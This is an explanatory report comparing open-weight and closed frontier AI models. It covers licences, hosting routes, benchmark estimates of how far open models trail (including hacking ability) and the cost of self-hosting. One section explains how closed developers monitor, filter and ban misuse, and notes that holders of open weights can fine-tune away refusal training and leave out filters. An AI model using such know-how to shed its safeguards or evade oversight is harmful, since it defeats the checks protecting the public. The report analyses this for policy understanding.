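# Open-weight and closed frontier AI models: cost, self-hosting, misuse risk and the strategy of release

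## Open weights, closed access and what each allows

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and produces more of it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, which is then called "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the "closed" model over the internet. Since 2023 both kinds have competed for the same users, and the choice between them has become a matter of company strategy and government policy.

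### Weights, tokens and training

During training, a model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of numerical values, called weights, until the model can predict and then generate similar material (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). The weights hold much of what the model has learned, and they are stored in one or more files that can be copied like any others. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. They contain 2.8 trillion parameters and fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which is about four and a half bits per parameter and makes for a slow download.

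A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a short word or part of one. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Providers bill by the token and usually charge more for output than for input. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026, it charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). At those rates, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer costs four cents.

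Many of the largest open-weight models use a design known as mixture-of-experts. A conventional network uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, or a little under 4%. Using fewer parameters per token reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory needed, because the next token may be routed to any of the experts.

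Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a company's own support records. This changes the weights, so anyone who has them can fine-tune the model on any examples they choose. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide which models to offer and can inspect the data customers send.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This needs only ordinary access through an API (the interface through which programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers), so developers can distill closed models too. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build open models at the institute Ai2, thinks much of open models' ability to keep up likely comes from constant distillation of closed ones. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also expects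 distillation to matter less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error.

### What "open-weight" leaves out

Open source is a stricter term than open weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI on 28 October 2024 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025). The definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep the data private but must describe all of them and list any that outsiders can obtain elsewhere.

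In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture of October 2026, Lambert reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code along with the weights, citing Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between weights-only releases and open source, since Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all of it.

Hardly any of the strongest downloadable models meet either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is typical. Its weights carry a very permissive licence, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists its training data and model-specific methods as undisclosed.

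Someone who downloads such a model can run, probe and alter it, but cannot rebuild it or inspect its training data. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine, and that a model might "phone home" with users' data. Weights cannot connect to a network on their own, so that risk comes mainly from the software around the model and any tools the user lets it use. Hidden tendencies acquired in training are harder to rule out.

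### What the licences permit

The licence determines what people may lawfully do with published weights. The simplest in common use is the MIT licence, a short software licence that lets anyone, free of charge, use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. A company can therefore alter an MIT-licensed model and sell access to it without paying the developer. Apache 2.0, the licence of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 4, is similarly permissive.

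In 2026 several developers moved their largest models to custom licences, which keep the weights free to download but place conditions on some commercial users. An article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), compares the main Chinese developers' terms. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert found that Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open combined nearly all the restrictions of the past few years.

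| Model | Licence | Main condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MIT | Keep the notice | Huxiu |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | MIT | Keep the notice | Lambert |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Custom | Security review for companies above $10 billion | Lambert |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Modified MIT | Display "Kimi K2" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Willison |
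| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Custom | Separate agreement for companies that sell access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Willison |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Custom | Separate agreement for model hosting, or for coding and office assistants, above $50 million in group revenue | Huxiu |
| MiniMax M3 | Custom | Authorisation for products that earn over $20 million a year; a label and a one-off notice below that | Huxiu |
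| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Custom | "Built with Muse" label, acceptable-use policy, separate licence above a revenue threshold | Lambert |

The revenue conditions mainly affect companies that resell access. Kimi K3's licence exempts internal use, and its threshold counts the whole corporate group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi. Huxiu gives the example of a start-up with $19 million in annual revenue, all from selling model access, which owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue may need an agreement as soon as it offers K3.

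Opinions differ on how many firms the clause affects. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. But SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of tokens, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, so within China the clause applies to few companies other than the big platforms.

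Terms also change from one release to the next. MiniMax barred all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission in April 2026, then relaxed the rule for M3 two months later. Alibaba restricted Qwen3.8-Max but left the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Users have to read the licence for the exact version, and even then may not know what it permits. Muse Spark Open's terms extend to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone may safely train another model on them. Courts have tested few of these clauses. Lambert says almost nobody obeys the labelling rules, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

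### Three ways to use an open-weight model

Developers often offer an open-weight model through their own API before they publish the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only through its own platform from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. K3.1 Pro reached the API on 23 October and became downloadable on 4 November. Each model was therefore closed in practice for eleven or twelve days, whatever Moonshot had promised. A customer who stays with the developer's API after the weights are published still uses the model much as they would use a closed one, because the developer runs the machines, receives the prompts and sets the price.

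Once a model's weights are public, a third-party host can run the model on its own hardware and sell access. On the day Moonshot released K3, Willison found seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. NVIDIA (2026) added GLM-5.2 to its hosting service on 2 July, sixteen days after the weights appeared on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish them. A customer who uses a third-party host sends prompts to that company, which may be in a different country from the developer and under different law. The customer can also change hosts without changing models.

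Self-hosting means running the weights on hardware the user owns or rents. The software is fairly simple to set up. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* gives one command to install vLLM, a program for serving models, and another to start it. The server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so software written for a closed service may need little more than a new address.

Hardware is the harder part, and the requirements vary widely. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to ETCentric's *Open-Weight Models Are a First from OpenAI in AWS Catalog* (2025). Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need about twenty such processors just to load. In return, users can keep their prompts on machines they control.

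A model can be available by several routes at once. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026 and sells access to it through its Bedrock cloud service, but customers can also download the weights and run them elsewhere (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*).

### Control after release

Every request to a closed model passes through servers that its developer controls. The developer can monitor those requests for signs of misuse, add a filter when a new kind of abuse appears, replace the model with a corrected version and ban an account. It can also withdraw the model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These controls are imperfect, since a banned user can open another account and a filter can miss some abuse, but the developer can keep responding for as long as the service runs.

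A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up most of that control. It can delete the download page, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. A corrected version replaces the old one only where users choose to install it. The developer also cannot see what people do with a copy on a private machine. A licence gives it a legal claim against a company it can identify, but is much less useful against an anonymous user. Google's terms for the first three generations of its Gemma models allowed the company to restrict use remotely, as Lambert notes, but a contract cannot switch off a copy on a disconnected computer.

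Open weights also let users remove safeguards. Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and because that training is stored in the weights, further training can undo it. Filters and monitoring are separate programs that someone running their own copy can leave out. A third-party host can add them back and ban abusive customers, but those customers may move to a less strict host or to their own hardware.

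Developers of open-weight models therefore have to build in protections before they release the weights. When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned, and it wanted to harden the model first. It released the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the weights. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because others would run it without Meta's protective systems, but still advised them to add guardrails.

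The same permanence appeals to legitimate users. A business that builds on a downloaded model can keep that exact version for as long as it likes, because no supplier can retire it, alter it or cut off access. Amazon (2026) says its customers want open weights for the control they give, though it also profits from renting out the machines that run the models.

### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta did much to popularise open-weight language models with LLaMA (February 2023), Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention to China's open models with R1 in January 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2 more than five years earlier (EMARKETER, *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models*). By February 2026 the leading open models were coming from China, whereas about a year earlier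 they had almost always come from Meta. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn.

As of December 2026 the main developers of closed frontier models are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini), with Meta's closed Muse Wonder models, announced in October, close behind. The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. In the United States they include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and the start-ups Thinking Machines and Reflection, and in Europe the French company Mistral. The two groups overlap: OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish the weights of some models while keeping their most capable ones closed. Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available closed models on 3 December and Kimi K3.1 Pro the open-weight ones, about three months behind by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind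 Are Open-Weight Models?*

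## Benchmark measurements of how far open-weight models trail

The three-month figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates published since late 2025 range from about two to ten months. Researchers use different tests and measure between different dates, so the same open-weight model can be three months behind in one study and seven in another.

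### How to compute a lag

The lag is calculated from scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, or on an index that combines several benchmarks. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had scored at least S, the lag is D − T.

Lambert gave a simple example of the lag in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, a June 2026 post in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. Lambert had been waiting for an open-weight model that could match Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, a program that works through a software task over many steps. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 204 days later, on 16 June 2026, a lag of nearly seven months.

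Lambert matched the two models by how well they worked in use, not by a score. In the same month, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the formula to scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. That gap is half of Lambert's figure for the same model on the same day.

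### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

Epoch calculated the 2026 figure by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and counting back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the scores, it refitted the index on many random resamplings of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamplings. This rule is generous, because a model that is probably weaker can still count as having caught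 up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. That two-month increase is larger than the one-month difference between Epoch's two studies.

Raschka measured individual releases instead, using another Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which makes models from different years comparable. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64. The three-month figure for K3.1 Pro counts to 3 December, 29 days after Moonshot published the weights. A lag counted this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on release and 177 two days later, or about six months. Epoch's average includes the time between releases, so it tends to be longer than a strong model's lag on release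 day.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks separated public tests, whose questions anyone can obtain, from private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 crossings, open-weight models trailed by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

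### Estimates of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

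The two ends of the newer range come from different tests. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also had models attack simulated networks, including one that required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may stall if it plans poorly, even if it hacks well.

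In October 2026, Barry reported a longer lag for a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the version of Epoch's index used for this estimate draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162, but caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

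Much of the difference from AISI's range arises because AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch counts back from October. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 came 176 days after GPT-5.4 and 127 days after GPT-5.5, or roughly four to six months, which is within AISI's range. A third group, Lyptus Research, used 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

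A single figure for hacking also leaves out large differences between skills. In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Chinese open-weight models were closing in on American ones at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, support the claim about finding flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of detecting vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. By the usual formula, GLM-5.3 had no lag behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym but had not yet caught up on ExploitBench.

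### Why the figures disagree

Many groups have tested GLM-5.2, and their results show how much the estimated gap depends on the measure. Two further estimates come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The SemiAnalysis estimate, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), combines four benchmarks of agent work.

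| What the test measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months | CAISI |
| Software, science, mathematics and hacking combined | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
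| Four benchmarks of agent work | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Usefulness as a coding agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.8 months | Interconnects |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |

The longest lags in the table are on long, many-step tasks. This fits the view that open-weight models trail further on such tasks than on short ones, but one model is weak evidence for a general rule.

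A lag also describes only the level an open-weight model has reached, not its distance from the current best. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Kimi K3.1 Pro came much closer in October 2026. Willison reported that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Closed models advanced again in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the October leaders, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

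A gap measured in points can give a different impression from a lag measured in months, even within one study. Epoch put the lag for early 2026 at four months and the average gap at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two measures can disagree because closed models' scores rise in jumps and Epoch's rule for catching up is lenient.

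Researchers must also decide which date to assign a lag to. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same benchmark thresholds on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. A backward-looking count assigns this lag to January and measures how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as the best open model of that date. A forward-looking count assigns it to September and measures how long the best closed model of that date kept its lead. All the estimates above are backward-looking, because nobody can yet time a lead that still stands. A forward-looking average for recent months would include only the leads that ended quickly, so it would be too short.

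The two counts can differ a lot. Ergo reached Claude Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's release, by Raschka's backward count. But Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that level on 4 November, so Fable 5's lead over all open-weight models lasted at most 148 days. Z.ai's founder had predicted in June that open weights would match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, and on this index they did. Neither count predicts when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the Progress Index against 337 for K3.1 Pro.

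### Tuning to the tests

Training a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark can raise its score without making it more useful. Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones, so its own estimates may understate the lag. The larger lag on private tests in the 17-benchmark analysis fits this suspicion, but faulty hosting could also explain it. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosts that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

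CAISI's assessment avoids that problem. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the installation. It also built PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table compares scores on PortBench and some of the public tests, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
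|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (public, mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| ExploitBench (public, hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. That is good evidence that Z.ai's public coding scores overstated the model's ability, though the table does not establish that tuning was the cause. The public science and mathematics tests are so easy for current models that every score is close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. ExploitBench is also public, but GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as much as either closed model on it. Some of the apparent difference between public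 and private tests is therefore due to how hard the tests are.

Trials on practical work also favour closed models. Epoch gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that none reliably met Epoch's standards, but the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark score, yet Cloutier and colleagues at the firm still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model, which tests of the weights alone would not measure.

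### Models that laboratories have not released

Every estimate here uses release dates, but a closed developer may use a model internally for months before customers can buy it. In principle, one could correct the estimated lag by adding the time the closed developer held its model back after training and subtracting the time the open-weight developer held back its own.

There are few data for that correction. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, as they assume, about 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable. Adding 114 days to Ergo's lag behind Fable 5 would raise it from 175 to 289 days, minus however long Amazon held Ergo before releasing it. Chinese developers have typically waited much less. Several told Lambert that they used to upload weights within hours of finishing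 training, though they have since slowed down.

The objection is therefore right about the size of the lag, and the true gap between laboratories is probably longer than the published figures. It is weaker against claims that the lag is shrinking, because closed developers also held models back in 2023, and for longer in these two examples.

### The dispute over whether the gap is closing

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest case that the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open-weight models took to catch the first leading closed model. They find that this time halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, DeepSeek's updated R1 caught up after 8.5 months, in May 2025. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus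 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

That trend rests on three eras, and the figure for the middle one, the reasoning era, depends heavily on the choice of tests. On Raschka's index, the original R1 had already matched o1-preview in January 2025, after 130 days. If we use 130 days instead of 8.5 months, catching up took longer in the agent era than in the reasoning era.

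The apparent trend also depends on the starting date. In yaroslavvb's series, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was smallest around R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Because these turning points are less than a month apart, the lag seems to shrink if measured from late 2024 in the first series but grow if measured from early 2025 in the second. Raschka's figures for leading releases show no steady trend, with a lag of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, then 130, 95 and 64 days.

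The drop in AISI's estimated lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is better evidence of narrowing because one institute ran similar tests in both periods, but it covers only hacking and a handful of models. Together, the studies suggest that the lag has risen and fallen within a range of several months, but they do not establish a lasting trend in either direction.

Lambert was surprised that the lag stayed stable, having expected it to grow as American laboratories bought far more computing power and export controls limited Chinese developers' access to chips. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed developers could still gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers of downloaded models mostly do not receive.

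### Usefulness and danger

A model's lag behind its competitors doesn't measure whether it can do the job a user needs. If last year's best closed model could sort a company's invoices reliably, an open-weight model six months behind today's best can probably do it too. But if only the newest closed model can manage a task, an open-weight model two months behind will still fail at it. By Lambert's account, GLM-5.2 scored modestly higher than GLM-5.1, but that was enough to cross the threshold of working as a general coding agent.

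The danger from open-weight models depends on their absolute ability as well as their lag. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. But progress is uneven. Epoch found that Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability. An open-weight model that matched it would bring that whole jump at once, even if the lag had been steady. AISI says its four-to-seven-month estimate, which compares GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, does not predict whether later open-weight models will make the same jump. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

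There is even less evidence for some models. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, with 41 tasks, and gave that estimate the widest margin of error of any model in the comparison.

Using more tokens can also make up for a model being months behind. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models could complete, in hours of human work. Raising the token limit from two million to ten million increased this length from 3.1 hours to 10.5 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Lyptus found that the length had been doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens were worth about ten months of progress, more than most estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models.

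## What it costs to run an open-weight model

Extra tokens can make up for a weaker model, but generating them takes machine time, which costs money. GLM-5.2 is free to download, but renting a server that can run it costs around $40 an hour, whether the server handles thousands of requests or none. The cost per token therefore depends heavily on how busy the server is.

### Memory and computation

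A server can answer quickly only if all of a model's weights fit in its graphics processors' fast memory. The memory required is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, puts the total at 753 billion and the file size at 1.51 terabytes, or two bytes per parameter.

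Z.ai also publishes a version with one byte per parameter, which needs about 744 gigabytes of memory. Eight Nvidia H200 processors, with 141 gigabytes each, provide 1,128 gigabytes. The server uses the remaining 384 gigabytes mainly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in each open conversation. Long conversations fill this cache quickly. Spheron (2026), which rents out processors, warns that a million-token context leaves little free memory on eight H200s.

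A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. GLM-5.2 therefore needs about 80 billion operations per token, compared with nearly 1.5 trillion if it used all its parameters. This makes a mixture-of-experts model expensive to load but fairly cheap to run once enough people use it.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found some evidence of this on a single H100, an older Nvidia processor. At full load and one byte per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, cost $0.21 per million output tokens, compared with $0.24 for a conventional model with 8 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the conventional model was cheaper, so cost does not depend on active parameters alone.

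### Why busy servers are cheaper

A model processes a prompt's tokens in parallel but writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the processor has to fetch weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If 30 people are waiting for their next token, the server can fetch a block of weights once and use it for everyone who needs it. Output per hour therefore rises steeply with the number of users, while the server's rent stays the same. Once the processor reaches its limit, further requests have to queue.

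Patil measured this by sending requests at seven rates, each with 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, on an H100 that cost $6.98 an hour.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Typical wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.05 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.11 seconds |
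| 50 | $0.32 | 0.42 seconds |
| 100 | $0.31 | 2.6 seconds |

One request a second is 86,400 a day, more than a company would send if each of its 1,000 employees made 50 short requests a day. The lowest costs come with delays that many users would not accept. When Patil required 99% of first tokens to arrive within 0.3 seconds and set a similar limit on the tokens after them, the lowest achievable cost rose by 13% to 91%, depending on the model.

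Storing weights at lower precision saves memory and usually time, because the processor has less data to fetch. Cutting from two bytes per parameter to one raised peak output by 31% for Patil's conventional model and by about 70% for the two mixture-of-experts models. But the older A100 doesn't natively support FP8, the one-byte format Patil used, and on it the same change made the conventional model 17% more expensive to run. At half a byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would fit on four H200s, though rounding the weights that far can make a model less accurate.

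Caching avoids repeated computation. A coding agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, and a server that has kept the intermediate results from earlier steps can avoid reprocessing most of the input. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that over 90% of input tokens are already in the cache when its own service handles coding work, and the service charges a tenth of the normal input price for them. In Patil's test, using prompts with shared openings, caching cut costs by 20 to 22% at full load and made almost no difference at low load.

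Another technique, speculative decoding, works best on lightly loaded machines. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once, so wrong predictions do little harm if there is spare capacity. However, *Kimi K3 from day zero* (umans.ai, 2026) reports that the technique reduced Kimi K3's output by 27% on one set-up with eight sessions running. The company is a small third-party host that served K3 on the day the weights were released.

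### The formula and a worked example

The cost of self-hosting can be written as:

**Cost per million tokens = hourly machine cost ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)**

Suppose a server costs $24 an hour and processes 5,000 tokens a second at full load. That is 18 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $24 ÷ 18, or $1.33. At 10% utilisation, the server processes only 1.8 million tokens for the same $24, so a million tokens cost $13.33.

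The server costs $17,520 for a 730-hour month, which would buy 4.38 billion tokens from an API that charges $4 per million. Self-hosting therefore breaks even at that monthly volume, which is one third of the server's capacity ($1.33 ÷ $4). The break-even volume depends only on the monthly bill and the API price, but the server's speed determines whether it can process that many tokens.

Many published comparisons leave out utilisation. Patil looked at more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% took only the model and the number of tokens as inputs. A calculator that assumes full load would estimate $1.33 for every user in the example, including one who will pay ten times as much.

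### GLM-5.2 at real prices

The speed in the example is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* measured 572 tokens a second per processor for GLM-5, an earlier model of similar size, while each user received 50 tokens a second. At that rate, eight processors would handle 4,576 tokens a second.

That count includes input tokens. Each test request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, so the fair comparison is with API prices for the same mixture. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, which averages $1.73 per million tokens. Anthropic charges $5 and $25 for its closed model Claude Opus 4.8, which averages $7.22.

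The $24 an hour, or $3 for each of the eight processors, is harder to find. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the H200 at $5.40 an hour. Spheron (2026) charged $38.96 an hour for eight on 27 November 2026, or $4.87 each, and GMI Cloud has advertised them at $2.60 each. Older processors have become more expensive to rent. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), Nvidia said in November that customers were renewing leases on its Hopper processors, the generation that includes the H200, at up to twice the original rent, even as token prices fell. SemiAnalysis estimates that a very large cloud company can own and run an H200 for $1.22 an hour.

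The table applies the formula to these prices, using the measured speed of GLM-5.

| Price per H200 per hour | Cost per million tokens at full load | Break-even utilisation against Z.ai's API | Break-even utilisation against Claude Opus 4.8 | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.22 (owner's cost) | $0.59 | 34% | 8% | SemiAnalysis |
| $2.60 | $1.26 | 73% | 17% | GMI Cloud |
| $4.87 | $2.36 | Impossible | 33% | Spheron |
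| $5.40 | $2.62 | Impossible | 36% | Nebius |

At Nebius's price, a customer who kept the server fully loaded day and night would still pay more per token than Z.ai charges. Large owners of hardware can serve the model for less because they pay less for each processor and can fill it with requests from many clients. Self-hosting GLM-5.2 becomes cheaper than using Opus 4.8 at about 4.4 billion tokens a month, but that saving comes from choosing a cheaper model, and buying GLM-5.2 through an API would save more.

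Newer processors do not obviously change the result. The cloud company Lambda ran GLM-5.2 on eight of Nvidia's B200s with 32 simultaneous requests and measured 7,270 tokens a second, four fifths of them input. At Nebius's price of $8.50 an hour per B200, a million tokens cost $2.60, while Z.ai charges $2.00 for the same mix of input and output. Both tests probably overstate the cost for a well-run server. Lambda's prompts were random, so the server could reuse little from its cache, and 32 requests may not have used its full capacity.

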